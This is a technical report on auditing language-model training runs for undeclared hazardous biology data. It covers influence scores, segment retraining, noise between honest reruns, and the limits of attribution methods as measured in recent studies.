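Large training steps cause a different error. The first-order formula assumes that the query's loss keeps falling at the same rate throughout a step. If the loss levels off, the formula overstates the fall, which could hide a real gap. Wang and colleagues measured this error for single steps of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Excluding the most extreme 20% of cases, the average error was generally below 5% at a learning rate of 0.001 and below 10% at 0.0001. They think the error was larger at the lower rate because the changes in loss were so small. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for curvature, reduced the errors to below 2% and 4%, respectively. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) also corrects for curvature when it breaks down the change in each example's loss between two checkpoints.

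The optimizer can cause a much larger error. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual examples changed the loss in single Adam steps in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. Scores that assumed plain gradient descent had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, compared with above 0.99 for scores that followed Adam's rule. A correlation of 0.84 might be good enough for ranking documents, but it doesn't establish whether the total is right, because multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the correlation unchanged. Adam can move a weight by about the learning rate even when its gradient is tiny, so if a typical gradient entry is 0.001, the plain formula could underestimate the movement about a thousandfold.

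Adam is easier to handle in a total than in individual scores because the auditor doesn't have to decide how much of each step belongs to which document. Eichin and colleagues show that once the running averages of squared gradients are known, an Adam step is a weighted sum of current and past gradients. An auditor with the saved optimizer state can therefore divide each entry of the average gradient by the same quantity that Adam used, at least at the checkpoints. Gradients from before the segment also affect its first few steps, but with a common setting their share of a step falls to about half a percent after 50 steps, which hardly matters in a segment of 1,000 steps.

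Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. No document causes this movement, but it can still change the query's loss. In a step with learning rate η and decay strength λ, it lowers the loss by about:

ηλ × w · ∇L(w, q)

If the result is negative, weight decay raised the loss. The auditor should compute this amount separately and add it to the explained fall. Its sign may change during training. Eichin and colleagues found that in EuroLLM, weight decay in the output embeddings (the weights that turn the model's internal state into a choice of token) lowered the loss at first but raised it after about 60,000 steps.

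### Calibrating on harmless queries

The auditor can't calculate all these errors exactly, but can measure how large a gap they normally produce by running the same calculation on harmless questions whose answers are known to be in the declared corpus. The auditor uses the same checkpoints and sampled documents, and records what share of each fall in loss is unexplained.

In the two-weight example, a third of the fall was unexplained. If the unexplained share for the harmless questions ranges from 25% to 40%, a third is ordinary and gives the auditor no evidence of missing documents. If the share ranges from 0% to 10%, a third would be strong evidence that the declaration is incomplete.

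The harmless questions must have the same form as the hazardous ones and be about as difficult. A question about the capital of France would be a poor choice, because the model probably learned the answer early in training from thousands of documents, and the errors at that stage may be different. Questions about crop diseases or veterinary drugs might be better if the filter did not remove documents on those subjects. The auditor should also match the length of the answers, the initial loss, and the stage of training at which the loss fell.

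The harmless questions can also be too similar to the hazardous ones. An undeclared set of virology papers would also teach the model ordinary biology, so harmless biology questions would show unexplained falls too, and the hazardous gap would look normal. The auditor could therefore include equally difficult questions from a distant subject, such as geology or contract law. If both the hazardous and harmless biology questions have much larger gaps than these, the undeclared data may cover biology in general.

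The number of harmless questions limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose the auditor uses 99 of them and the hazardous query has the largest gap. If the questions are comparable and the declaration is complete, this would happen by chance 1% of the time. But the auditor will probably check every segment, and over 18 independent segments the chance of at least one such false alarm is about one in six.

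*OVIG* (2026), a method for checking training by comparing gradients, also relies on measurement to determine how much variation is harmless. It checks for differences in how training was run, but does not test what a model learned from particular documents.

Even a well-calibrated gap of 0.3 doesn't mean that the model's loss would have been 0.3 higher without the undeclared documents. Eichin and colleagues tested whether their scores could predict the effect of removing training images from two small datasets. The scores predicted it about as well as TracIn did, but none of the methods they tried predicted it well.

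### Normalized scores do not add up

This test cannot use the unit-normalized scores that work best for finding relevant documents. Chang and colleagues found that unit normalization was critical for tracing facts, because without it their searches often returned long, irrelevant texts with large gradients. But in plain gradient descent, a document with a large gradient also has a large effect on the weights, so the total must include its gradient without normalization.

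Normalizing can even change the sign of the total. Suppose the gradients are (10, 0) for document C, (0, 1) for document D, and (−1, 2) for the query. The ordinary dot products with the query are −10 and 2, which add to −8, so training on both documents raises the query's loss. After normalizing all three gradients, the scores are about −0.45 and 0.89. Their sum is positive, which would wrongly be read as a fall in the loss.

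The auditor can't fix this afterwards by multiplying the total by a constant, because the documents' gradients had different lengths. An auditor who wants both a total and a ranking needs to compute two sets of scores, or store the lengths along with the normalized gradients. Random projection doesn't cause this problem.

### Running a segment again

Segment retraining avoids the gradient approximations because it reruns training on every declared document with the real optimizer, step sizes and weight decay. The auditor compares the query's loss in the retrained model with its loss at the developer's next checkpoint.

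Suppose the whole fall in loss, from 3.0 to 2.1, happened in one segment. If the auditor's rerun ends with a loss of 2.4, the declared documents reproduce 0.6 of the fall but not the other 0.3. The auditor can use a single rerun to check any number of queries, including harmless ones.

Choi and colleagues compare the weights instead of the loss on particular queries. Let w₁ and w₂ be the developer's checkpoints at the two ends of the segment, and let ŵ be the weights at the end of the rerun. With ‖·‖ for the length of a vector, their measure is:

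reproduction error = ‖ŵ − w₂‖ ÷ [(‖ŵ − w₁‖ + ‖w₂ − w₁‖) / 2]

The error is the distance between the two runs' endpoints divided by the average distance the runs moved. It is 0 if the runs end at the same weights, and about 1.41 if they move equally far at right angles to each other. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is almost always below a chosen tolerance.

A biosecurity audit could use both comparisons. The distance between weights might reveal any kind of undeclared data, including data unrelated to virology. The hazardous queries show whether the model learned the hazardous knowledge from the missing data. They might also detect a small set of papers that barely changed the overall distance, although Choi and colleagues did not test this.

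### Noise between honest reruns

Rerunning training on exactly the right data will usually still give slightly different weights. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) explain one reason in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. Machine-learning software often runs quick tests to choose the fastest routine for each operation, and different routines may add numbers in different orders. Computers round after each addition, so the order slightly affects the result. Later training steps can amplify these differences.

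According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers can make training repeatable on one platform with careful settings, but exact agreement is generally not guaranteed across GPU types or software versions. An auditor may therefore need the developer's hardware and software to get an exact match, and the developer must have used those settings in the original training run.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an idea of how large the noise can get. Its researchers twice trained a model with 150 million weights, using the same seed, code and settings. They compared the runs on several evaluation sets between steps 1,250 and 7,500, and on the set where the runs differed most, the difference ranged from 2.6% to 15.6%, depending on the step. At one step, the two runs' weights were 1.12 apart on the researchers' measure, compared with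 1.41 for runs with different seeds.

These runs started from scratch, so the differences had thousands of steps to grow. A rerun of one segment starts from the developer's own checkpoint and should stay closer to the original run. Even so, the results suggest an auditor should keep segments short and not treat every mismatch as evidence of cheating.

The noise sets the smallest gap that the auditor can detect. To measure it, the auditor can rerun the same segment several times. Suppose four reruns end with losses of 2.40, 2.38, 2.43 and 2.39 on the hazardous query. Their standard deviation is about 0.02, so a developer's checkpoint with a loss of 2.1 would stand out. But if an undeclared document lowered the loss by only 0.03, to 2.37, the auditor could not distinguish its effect from noise.

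A dishonest developer could try to exploit this tolerance with a data forging attack, replacing a batch in the training record with different data that produces nearly the same change in weights and blaming the remaining difference on hardware. Suliman and colleagues found that existing attacks produced errors often several orders of magnitude larger than the real hardware noise. They recommend that the auditor set the tolerance no higher than the noise observed in honest reruns. They compared only single training steps, however, and noise builds up over a whole segment, which might let a forger hide larger errors.

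### Adding undeclared data to GPT-2

Choi and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect undeclared data in a real training run. They trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, in 18 segments of 1,000 steps. They secretly added data to the first, tenth or last segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from GitHub, a code-sharing website. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds and compared the results with runs that had no added data.

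They tried three ways of detecting the addition:

| Check | What the auditor measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization test | Whether the model fits the declared documents unusually well just after training on them | No difference from an honest run |
| Weight change | How far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints | A suspicious spike at the altered segment |
| Segment retraining | How far the rerun ends from the developer's checkpoint | A larger distance than between honest reruns |

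The memorization test failed because the developer had trained on all the declared documents. The test only works on documents that the auditor has, and the auditor did not have the added ones.

Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia, a public family of language models whose exact data order is known. They used the smallest model in their study, which has 70 million weights, and added 1/32 (about 3%) more data from the same source to one segment. Across five seeds, segment retraining again distinguished the altered segment from an honestly reported one. The weight changes showed a suspicious spike when the altered segment was in the middle of training.

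The additions were large compared with what a biosecurity auditor might be looking for. In the GPT-2 experiment, the 50% addition was about 245 million tokens and the 5% addition about 25 million. Assuming 10,000 tokens per scientific paper, the smaller addition was equivalent to about 2,500 papers. Code is also very different from ordinary web text, so it may have moved the weights in unusual directions. A few dozen virology papers among other scientific writing would probably be harder to detect.

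Even when retraining can detect an addition, the auditor has to rerun a segment that contains it. Choi and colleagues suggest rerunning segments with unusual weight changes or sudden jumps in the loss on held-out text, plus a few chosen at random. Random choices work well if the developer added data throughout training, but if only one of 18 segments contains undeclared data, three random segments have a one-in-six chance of including it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would not catch a developer who added a modest amount of data to a few segments.

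A developer could also hide the spike in weight changes by removing some declared documents from the segment to make room for the undeclared ones. Choi and colleagues developed a separate memorization test for missing documents, but they note that a combination of attacks might defeat defences that work against each attack alone. A developer might also temporarily use a lower learning rate than it reported, which would make the weights change less.

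The unexplained loss reduction could help an auditor choose which segments to rerun. Weight changes reflect all the training data in a segment, so a few papers may not affect them noticeably, but the loss on the hazardous queries is more specific. If that loss falls sharply in one segment, and the declared documents explain much less of the fall than they do for comparable harmless questions, that segment is a good one to rerun first. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on a model with known undeclared documents.

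### Newer tests of added data

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared Choi and colleagues' statistical check with their own new system. They also found that the check could not reliably detect added data. This supports the negative half of the earlier result, but they did not test segment retraining on a larger model.

Their own system records a compact fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer state and the data at every training step. It also replays a random 1% of the steps to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. In their experiments, the system detected data additions with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour in a model. They ran it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In a run with 2 billion weights, it increased training time by at most 19%.

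Random replays are less effective when undeclared data affects only a few training steps. If the system replays 1% of steps and every replay of an altered step exposes it, the system has a 1% chance of catching a single altered step. The chance of catching at least one rises to about 63% with 100 altered steps and 99% with about 460. The system also has to run during training, so it can't help an auditor who arrives later and has only ordinary checkpoints.

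### What a gap can locate

If the rerun does not match the developer's checkpoint, the segment differs from the declaration in some way. The cause could be an undeclared document, but the developer might instead have misreported the learning rate or trained on another model's probabilities rather than on text. A wrong learning rate would probably affect the harmless queries as well, so a mismatch confined to the hazardous ones makes missing virology data more likely.

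The auditor still can't tell which document is missing. The rerun gives a difference between two sets of weights, which combines the effects of all the undeclared data with hardware noise. Many different collections of documents could have produced nearly the same difference. Ten copies of one paper might have much the same effect as ten papers on the same subject, and a textbook chapter could teach the same facts as either. The difference can point to a segment, but the auditor needs a particular document's text to connect the difference to that document.

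## How accurate influence scores are on language models

An auditor who has the text of some documents can rank them by influence score to see which seem to have lowered the loss on the hazardous queries most. Researchers test how reliable such rankings are in two ways. In a removal test, they retrain the model without some documents and check whether the scores predicted the change. In a fact-tracing test, they ask the model for a fact and check whether the highest-scoring documents state it. Some scoring methods do well on one test and badly on the other.

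### Predicting the effect of removing data

In a removal test, leaving out one document among millions usually changes the model so little that random differences between training runs hide the effect. *RL-IF* (2026), which applies attribution to reinforcement learning, describes the signal-to-noise ratio of single examples as extremely low.

Researchers therefore tend to remove many documents at once and compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

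1. Choose many random subsets of the training data.
2. For each subset, add up the influence scores of its documents to predict how well the model would do on the query.
3. Retrain the model on each subset and measure how well it actually does.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

An LDS of 1 means the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means the predicted order is uncorrelated with the real one.

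Suppose an auditor trains four models, leaving a different tenth of the corpus out of each. The influence scores predict that the loss on a hazardous query will rise by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The measured rises are 0.03, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02. The scores put the first two models in the wrong order, and the last two as well, which gives an LDS of 0.6. The predictions are far too large, but this doesn't affect the LDS, which depends only on the order. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that a method's scores add up to the right total.

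In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) ran this test on a model with 50 million weights and a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text. Their queries came from five question sets covering science, common sense and logic. They compared their own method, also called GRASP, with TracIn, TRAK and BM25. TRAK compresses gradients and corrects them for curvature. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, and it uses no gradients.

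| Method | Average LDS | Pairs of subsets in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.051 | about 52% |
| TRAK | 0.118 | about 54% |
| TracIn | 0.174 | about 56% |
| GRASP | 0.361 | about 62% |

The last column converts each correlation into the chance of correctly ordering two random subsets, assuming predictions and results follow bell curves. Guessing would give 50%. For GRASP, Min and colleagues also measured this chance directly and got 62%.

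TracIn may be able to do better than 0.174. Min and colleagues used a lighter version, which computed gradients for only a small part of the model, compressed them to 128 numbers and compared them by cosine similarity. It combined five checkpoints, weighted by learning rate. The experiment doesn't show how the full formula would score.

GRASP's advantage comes mostly from how it combines documents. Adding up scores treats each document's effect as independent of the others, but a model learns very little from the second of two nearly identical papers. GRASP therefore adjusts a subset's total for overlap in how its documents would change the model. Without that adjustment, its average LDS was only 0.086, lower than TracIn's. An auditor who adds up the scores of several hundred similar virology papers may badly misjudge their joint effect.

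Quirke and colleagues ran a removal test on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 50 held-out passages as queries and retraining the model 400 times. MAGIC, which computes a derivative through all of training, had an average LDS of 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates that calculation from a few checkpoints, scored 0.387. EK-FAC, a version of influence functions that approximates the Hessian in detail, scored 0.257, and TrackStar scored 0.184.

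MAGIC's result also shows that retraining noise was low in this experiment, since no method could predict the results so well if they had depended heavily on chance. The other methods' lower accuracy must therefore come mostly from their own errors. But an auditor without the undeclared batches can't count on MAGIC being this accurate.

TrackStar's LDS of 0.184 can't be meaningfully compared with TracIn's 0.174, because the two scores come from different experiments. Min and colleagues pretrained small models and tested them on benchmark questions, while Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model already trained on English and used queries that resembled the training text. The share of data removed, the length of training and the amount of compression can also change an LDS. No attribution method appears in both experiments, so the two sets of figures can't be put on one scale.

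### What the correlations mean for one document

An LDS measures a method's accuracy over whole subsets, while an auditor may want to know about one paper. A correlation of 0.174 means the predicted ranks account for only about 3% of the variation in the measured ranks. With a method this weak, a document's position in the list justifies very little beyond reading the document.

The results get worse as less data is removed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GRASP's correlation was 0.49 when Min and colleagues removed 20% of the data, 0.28 when they removed 5%, and 0.21 when they removed 1%. In a pool of 10 billion tokens, 1% is 100 million tokens, or about 10,000 scientific papers at 10,000 tokens each. The undeclared material in a biosecurity case could be much smaller.

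Retraining noise probably causes part of the decline. When two subsets are almost identical, much of the difference between the retrained models is due to chance, which even perfect scores could not predict. Min and colleagues checked the noise by retraining 30 of their SciQ subsets with three random seeds. The correlation averaged 0.216 for TracIn (standard deviation 0.038) and 0.414 for GRASP (standard deviation 0.046). The gap between the methods was larger than the noise, but this doesn't show how high a perfect method would have scored.

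Deng and colleagues avoided most of this noise by leaving one example out of one training step and changing nothing else. On language models, they found these rank correlations between predicted and measured effects:

| Model and training | Formula that assumes plain gradient descent | Formula that follows AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia text | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
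| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The ranges cover three learning rates for each model, with the best results at the lowest rate. These figures are more encouraging than most of the LDS results, but they don't apply to TracIn. Both formulas track an example's effect through every later training step, which requires more information than an auditor has with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

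Accuracy also depends on when a document appears in training. In tests on two small image networks, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when few training steps remained. If language models behave the same way, an auditor can trust the ranking of documents used late in training more than the ranking of those used early.

Even with a correlation of 0.8 over all examples, there can be serious mistakes at the top of the list, which is the part an auditor will read. Min and colleagues warn against treating attribution scores as proof that a single document caused a behaviour. They recommend reporting uncertainty and running negative controls, such as checking whether unrelated documents also get high scores.

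### Finding documents that state the fact

Removal tests are impractical for large models because they require hundreds of training runs, whereas fact tracing requires only one. Researchers choose facts the model might have learned, rank the training documents for each fact, and look for documents that state it.

Chang and colleagues did this for a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages in its training data. They used 5,415 facts, each written as a sentence for the model to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". A separate language model judged whether each top-ranked passage stated the fact. The researchers checked 200 of its judgments by hand and found that 13% of the passages it had accepted did not state the fact, and 11% of those it had rejected did.

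They summarized each ranking with the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The reciprocal rank for a fact is 1 divided by the position of the first passage that states it. The MRR is the average over all the facts, so a perfect ranking has an MRR of 1. If the first correct passages for three facts are in positions 1, 4 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3, or 0.45.

| Method | MRR | Facts with a correct passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after training on a top passage |
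|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| Gecko (compares texts by meaning) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| BM25 (compares words) | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |

The dot product is the method in the table closest to TracIn. It almost never found a passage that stated the fact, mainly because long texts with large gradients scored higher than the relevant ones. The test used only the final checkpoint and corrected the gradients for the optimizer, so it did not follow the full TracIn formula. Earlier checkpoints might have helped with facts the model learned early, but Chang and colleagues did not test this.

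TrackStar did much better, ranking a correct passage in the top ten of 365 million for about half of the facts. BM25, an ordinary word search that doesn't use the model, did better still. An auditor who only wants to find documents containing a particular fact should start with a word search.

The size of the collection has a large effect on these results. Earlier researchers gave each method only 300 wrong passages per fact to sort through. In that setting, Chang and colleagues got an MRR of 0.401 from TRAK, but it fell to 0.001 when they used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They attribute this mostly to the loss that TRAK uses and its lack of unit normalization. An auditor should therefore be wary of any method whose only good results come from a few hundred candidate documents.

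### Why influential passages may not contain the fact

In the last column of the table, TrackStar and gradient cosine move ahead of BM25 and Gecko. For each fact, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one step on each of the top ten passages separately, measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose, and averaged the results. TrackStar's passages raised the probability about two and a half times as much as BM25's, although fewer of them stated the fact.

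BM25's mistakes were only part of the reason for this. The researchers ran a smaller version of the test on Wikipedia sentences already labelled as stating each fact. Training on these sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the passages TrackStar selected. A passage can therefore raise the probability of an answer more than a sentence that plainly states it.

Chang and colleagues looked at the top passages and found several reasons:

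- **General expectations.** If many passages contain the word "English", the model becomes more likely to give it as the answer to any question about a language.
- **Names.** The model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name.
- **Indirect evidence.** For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, a top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam.
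- **Facts learned early.** By the final checkpoint, a passage that states a familiar fact may have almost no gradient left, so less relevant passages rank above it.
- **Noise.** For a question about where Cadillac began, the top passage advertised a comedy podcast.

For facts that appeared in 100 to 1,000 training passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. Another 40% contained at least part of a name from that fact.

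An audit could run into all of these. For a question about how a virus enters cells, the highest-scoring documents might include papers on related viruses and harmless texts that often mention the same receptor, none of which would have to contain the hazardous answer. So a high score for a declared document doesn't prove that the developer's filter missed something, and the auditor has to read the document to find out.

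The one-step test measures what the finished model would learn from a passage now, so it doesn't show which passages originally taught the model, either. A paper that taught the model a fact early in training may have little effect when the model trains on it again. The test also favors TrackStar because TrackStar uses gradients from the same checkpoint.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed a test closer to the auditor's question. They trained one model on a full corpus and a second on the same corpus without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which is evidence that the first model had learned the answer from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence methods gave those sentences high scores.

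Researchers compared TrackStar with a plain gradient comparison and another version of influence functions, using GPT-2-style models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern being traced. How often they did depended on the subject, the method and the size of the training run.

The experiment's design assumes that particular sentences carry the knowledge. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a model can also combine information from many sentences, in which case no filter would isolate the source. An auditor faces the same problem when a model may have inferred hazardous knowledge from permitted papers.

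### When word matching fails

BM25 has an advantage in many fact-tracing tests because the question and the passages that answer it share unusual names. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove this advantage by replacing names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft. The altered documents formed a coherent set of false facts and shared fewer words with the queries.

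With these documents, gradient methods did better. For a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, gradient cosine had an MRR of 0.970, compared with 0.826 for BM25. The plain dot product had only 0.303, so normalization again mattered. But a method that compares the model's internal activations and computes no gradients reached 0.965, so the benefit may come from using the model's internals in general rather than gradients in particular.

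Jiao and colleagues found no method that was best on every task, and another of their tests is a warning for biosecurity audits. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe chatbot examples among 10,000 harmless ones and used attribution to look for them. They then added safe examples written in a similar style, such as refusals of dangerous requests. On the same Llama model, the accuracy of LESS, the fine-tuning selection method described earlier, fell from 0.63 to 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The accuracy of a classifier trained to recognise unsafe content fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

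Documents on biology pose a similar problem. A laboratory safety manual and a dangerous protocol might name the same pathogens and equipment, and so might receive similar influence scores. An auditor could run a content classifier over the top-ranked documents to tell the two apart.

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark to find out which properties of a dataset cause attribution to fail. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so the fine-tuning documents were the only possible source of those facts. In one task, the documents taught the model that a made-up function always returns a particular value. They varied the number of documents that taught each fact, and in some versions added distractors, which looked like the test questions but concerned other functions.

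As the number of documents teaching each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. The other gradient methods, including TracIn and SOURCE, always found less than 35%. With distractors added, TRAK found close to none of the documents, while BM25 still did well because each function had a unique name.

Much of the failure came from averaging over whole documents. In one of the hardest versions of the task, with 50 documents per fact and distractors, a gradient dot product found 1% of the right documents. Scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%. Replacing the ordinary loss with the negative log-odds raised it to 35% when used alone, and to 100% when combined with the token scoring.

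This is a large improvement from two simple changes, and an auditor should probably try them. But the model had just learned the invented facts from a small fine-tuning set, and the useful tokens were easy to separate from the rest. An auditor searching pretraining data would be looking for a few sentences among hundreds of millions of documents, many of them on the same subject.

*DataDignity* (2026) uses 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles to test whether an auditor can find the source of an answer. It also includes articles on the same topic that omit the facts needed to answer the question, to test whether a method finds real support or only a similar subject. An auditor could make a similar decoy by deleting the crucial sentences from a virology paper, then check whether the score falls.

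Word matching also needs enough words in the query. *DebugLM* (2026) tested whether BM25 could trace a model's responses to the datasets they came from. On WMDP, the question set that includes WMDP-Bio, BM25 succeeded 0% of the time, which the paper attributes to the short outputs. If the model's whole answer is "B", BM25 has almost nothing to match. An auditor should instead search for the text of the question and the correct option.

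### Answer format and multiple-choice queries

Gradient methods can also give misleading results on multiple-choice questions. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether two questions have matching gradients because they need the same knowledge or because their answers have the same form.

The researchers rewrote the questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading, arithmetic, science and computer code, in seven answer formats. The formats included true or false, a choice of four options, and JSON, a structured text format used by computer programs. This gave them 35 datasets, so they could vary the subject and the format independently.

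The researchers took 64 examples from each dataset and computed the gradient of the loss on each answer. For each pair of datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between examples from one and examples from the other. Individual gradients are noisy, so they divided this average by a measure of how well examples within each dataset match one another:

corrected cosine = average cosine between A and B ÷ √(average cosine within A × average cosine within B)

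If the average cosine is 0.04 between the datasets and 0.1 within each of them, the corrected cosine is 0.4.

The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between datasets on different subjects whose answers had the same kind of format, and about 0 between datasets with the same questions but different kinds of answer format. Changing a science question from multiple choice to true or false therefore removed nearly all the similarity, even though the model needed the same knowledge to answer it.

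The pattern held across eight models from four families, with 1 billion to 13 billion weights. It also held at ten checkpoints from one model's pretraining, taken from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens into training, so an auditor can't avoid the problem by choosing an earlier checkpoint.

Kim and colleagues also examined the training examples that LESS selected for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Examples with a single letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool it came from, so the format affected what LESS selected. But they made up only about 3% of the selection, because they were only 0.9% of the pool.

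These experiments used fine-tuning examples, with gradients computed only on the answers. A pretraining document has no separate answer, so its gradient reflects the whole text. Kim and colleagues describe the influence of pretraining documents as a different kind of influence, and mention evidence that it can depend on more abstract relationships. Their result therefore doesn't prove that format will dominate an auditor's influence scores for virology papers.

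An audit query could still have this problem. If an auditor uses WMDP-Bio questions and computes the loss on the letter of the right answer, the gradient may mostly reflect how to choose a letter. The highest-scoring documents could then be ordinary biology quizzes. TrackStar's correction for the queries' shared features is meant to reduce this problem.

O'Brien and colleagues' version of the questions hides the options and scores the text of each answer, which should reduce the risk of matching documents by format. It would also help to write each question in several formats and look for documents that rank highly for all of them, because a document that ranks highly only for the multiple-choice version probably matches only the format.

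Sindlinger and colleagues use another approach that could help. They compute a document's score for the correct answer and subtract its score for a wrong answer to the same question:

contrast score = influence on the correct answer − influence on a wrong answer

The two answers share a format and a subject, so the subtraction should remove much of the influence that comes from these similarities. WMDP-Bio already provides three wrong answers for each question. The auditor should again use the full text of the answers rather than their letters, because a difference between letters might only reflect whether a document makes the model more likely to output "B" than "C".

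Influence scores don't help if the model can't answer the questions. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that accuracy close to chance limits what attribution can show. A model that gets 27% on four-option questions may be guessing on nearly all of them, in which case an auditor would be tracing the sources of lucky guesses. It would be better to keep only the questions that the model answers correctly in several wordings.

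### Larger models

Most of these results come from small models. In larger models, the most influential texts may be more likely to state the fact in question. Chang and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights. TrackStar's MRR rose with both model size and the amount of training. They suggest that more capable models rely more on texts that state a fact and less on guesses from names and common answers.

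If the trend continues, influence scores should be more useful on the large models that worry biosecurity experts most. But even in the 8-billion-weight model, sentences that stated a fact had less effect than the text TrackStar selected. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights and found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

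Using a larger model doesn't seem to fix every problem. The effect of answer format was just as clear in the largest models that Kim and colleagues tested as in the smallest. Removal tests have also been run only on much smaller models than fact tracing has. Min and colleagues used a model with 50 million weights because they had to retrain it for every subset, and Deng and colleagues stopped at 1 billion because of the computation required. Nobody has measured how well TracIn predicts the effect of removing a document from the pretraining of a large commercial model.

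### What attribution is for

Matlin and colleagues argue that the main use of attribution should be to improve future training data. A ranking of documents applies only to the training run it came from, but if researchers can work out what the influential documents have in common, they can test that property on new data and use it to choose documents for other models. This is a position paper and reports no new experiments.

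This goal differs from that of an auditor, who wants to know what happened in one past run. But the paper separates claims that an auditor could easily confuse. An influence score can support the claim that a document contributed to a result, if the researcher states which result and which alternative they mean, but it can't show why the document contributed. An auditor who notices that the top documents all discuss viruses has a hypothesis, which they still need to test on different evidence or by changing the training data.

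Matlin and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used influence functions to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The document scores mixed the influence of common words that toxic and harmless texts share, odd tokens in harmless texts, and passages that were toxic. The team then subtracted the influence on non-toxic queries and looked for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens. Suppressing about 2% of the tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency. The original ranking contained useful information, but the researchers could show this only by changing the data and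 retraining.

The variety of methods creates a further risk in a dispute between an auditor and a developer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim, despite negative results from other methods. A developer could present a ranking that puts harmless documents first, and an auditor could keep trying methods until one put a suspicious paper at the top. To reduce this risk, the two sides could agree on the method, checkpoints and query wording before either computes a score.

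## What a high score for an undeclared document proves

An auditor can compute an influence score for any text, whether or not the developer trained on it, because any text has a gradient at every checkpoint, as Garima and colleagues point out. For a text outside the training set, a TracIn score estimates how much the text would have lowered the query's loss if training had visited it at each checkpoint, although the text had no effect on the checkpoints themselves. A high score for an undeclared paper therefore shows that the paper could have taught the model the hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't show that the paper was in the training set.

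In the two-weight example, the declared documents A and B left 0.3 of the fall in loss unexplained. Suppose the auditor finds a third document, C, that the developer did not declare. Its gradients are (1, 1) at checkpoint 1 and (0, 1) at checkpoint 2, where the query's gradients are (1, 2) and (1, 0):

score of C = 0.1 × (1 + 2) + 0.05 × (0 + 0) = 0.3

C fills the gap exactly, but this doesn't prove that the model trained on C, because other texts would fill it too. A text with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 7) also scores 0.3, as does one with gradients (−1, 2) and (0, 0), and three texts that score 0.1 each would fill the gap together. The auditor can narrow the candidates by using more queries, since a document that fits the gaps for 200 different hazardous questions is less likely to fit by accident. Even then, a paper on the same experiment as the true source would probably fit about as well.

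The true source could score lower than a similar paper that the developer never used. The source's gradient may have shrunk by the checkpoint that TracIn uses, while the unused paper's gradient has not. An auditor who goes by the higher score may therefore choose the wrong paper.

### Near-copies and declared documents

A scientific paper often exists as a preprint, a conference version and a journal article, with nearly the same text and so nearly the same gradients. If the developer trained on the preprint, the journal article will also get a high score. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership a blurred target for this reason. A text outside the training set may overlap heavily with texts inside it, and a paraphrased training document may keep its sensitive content without matching the original wording.

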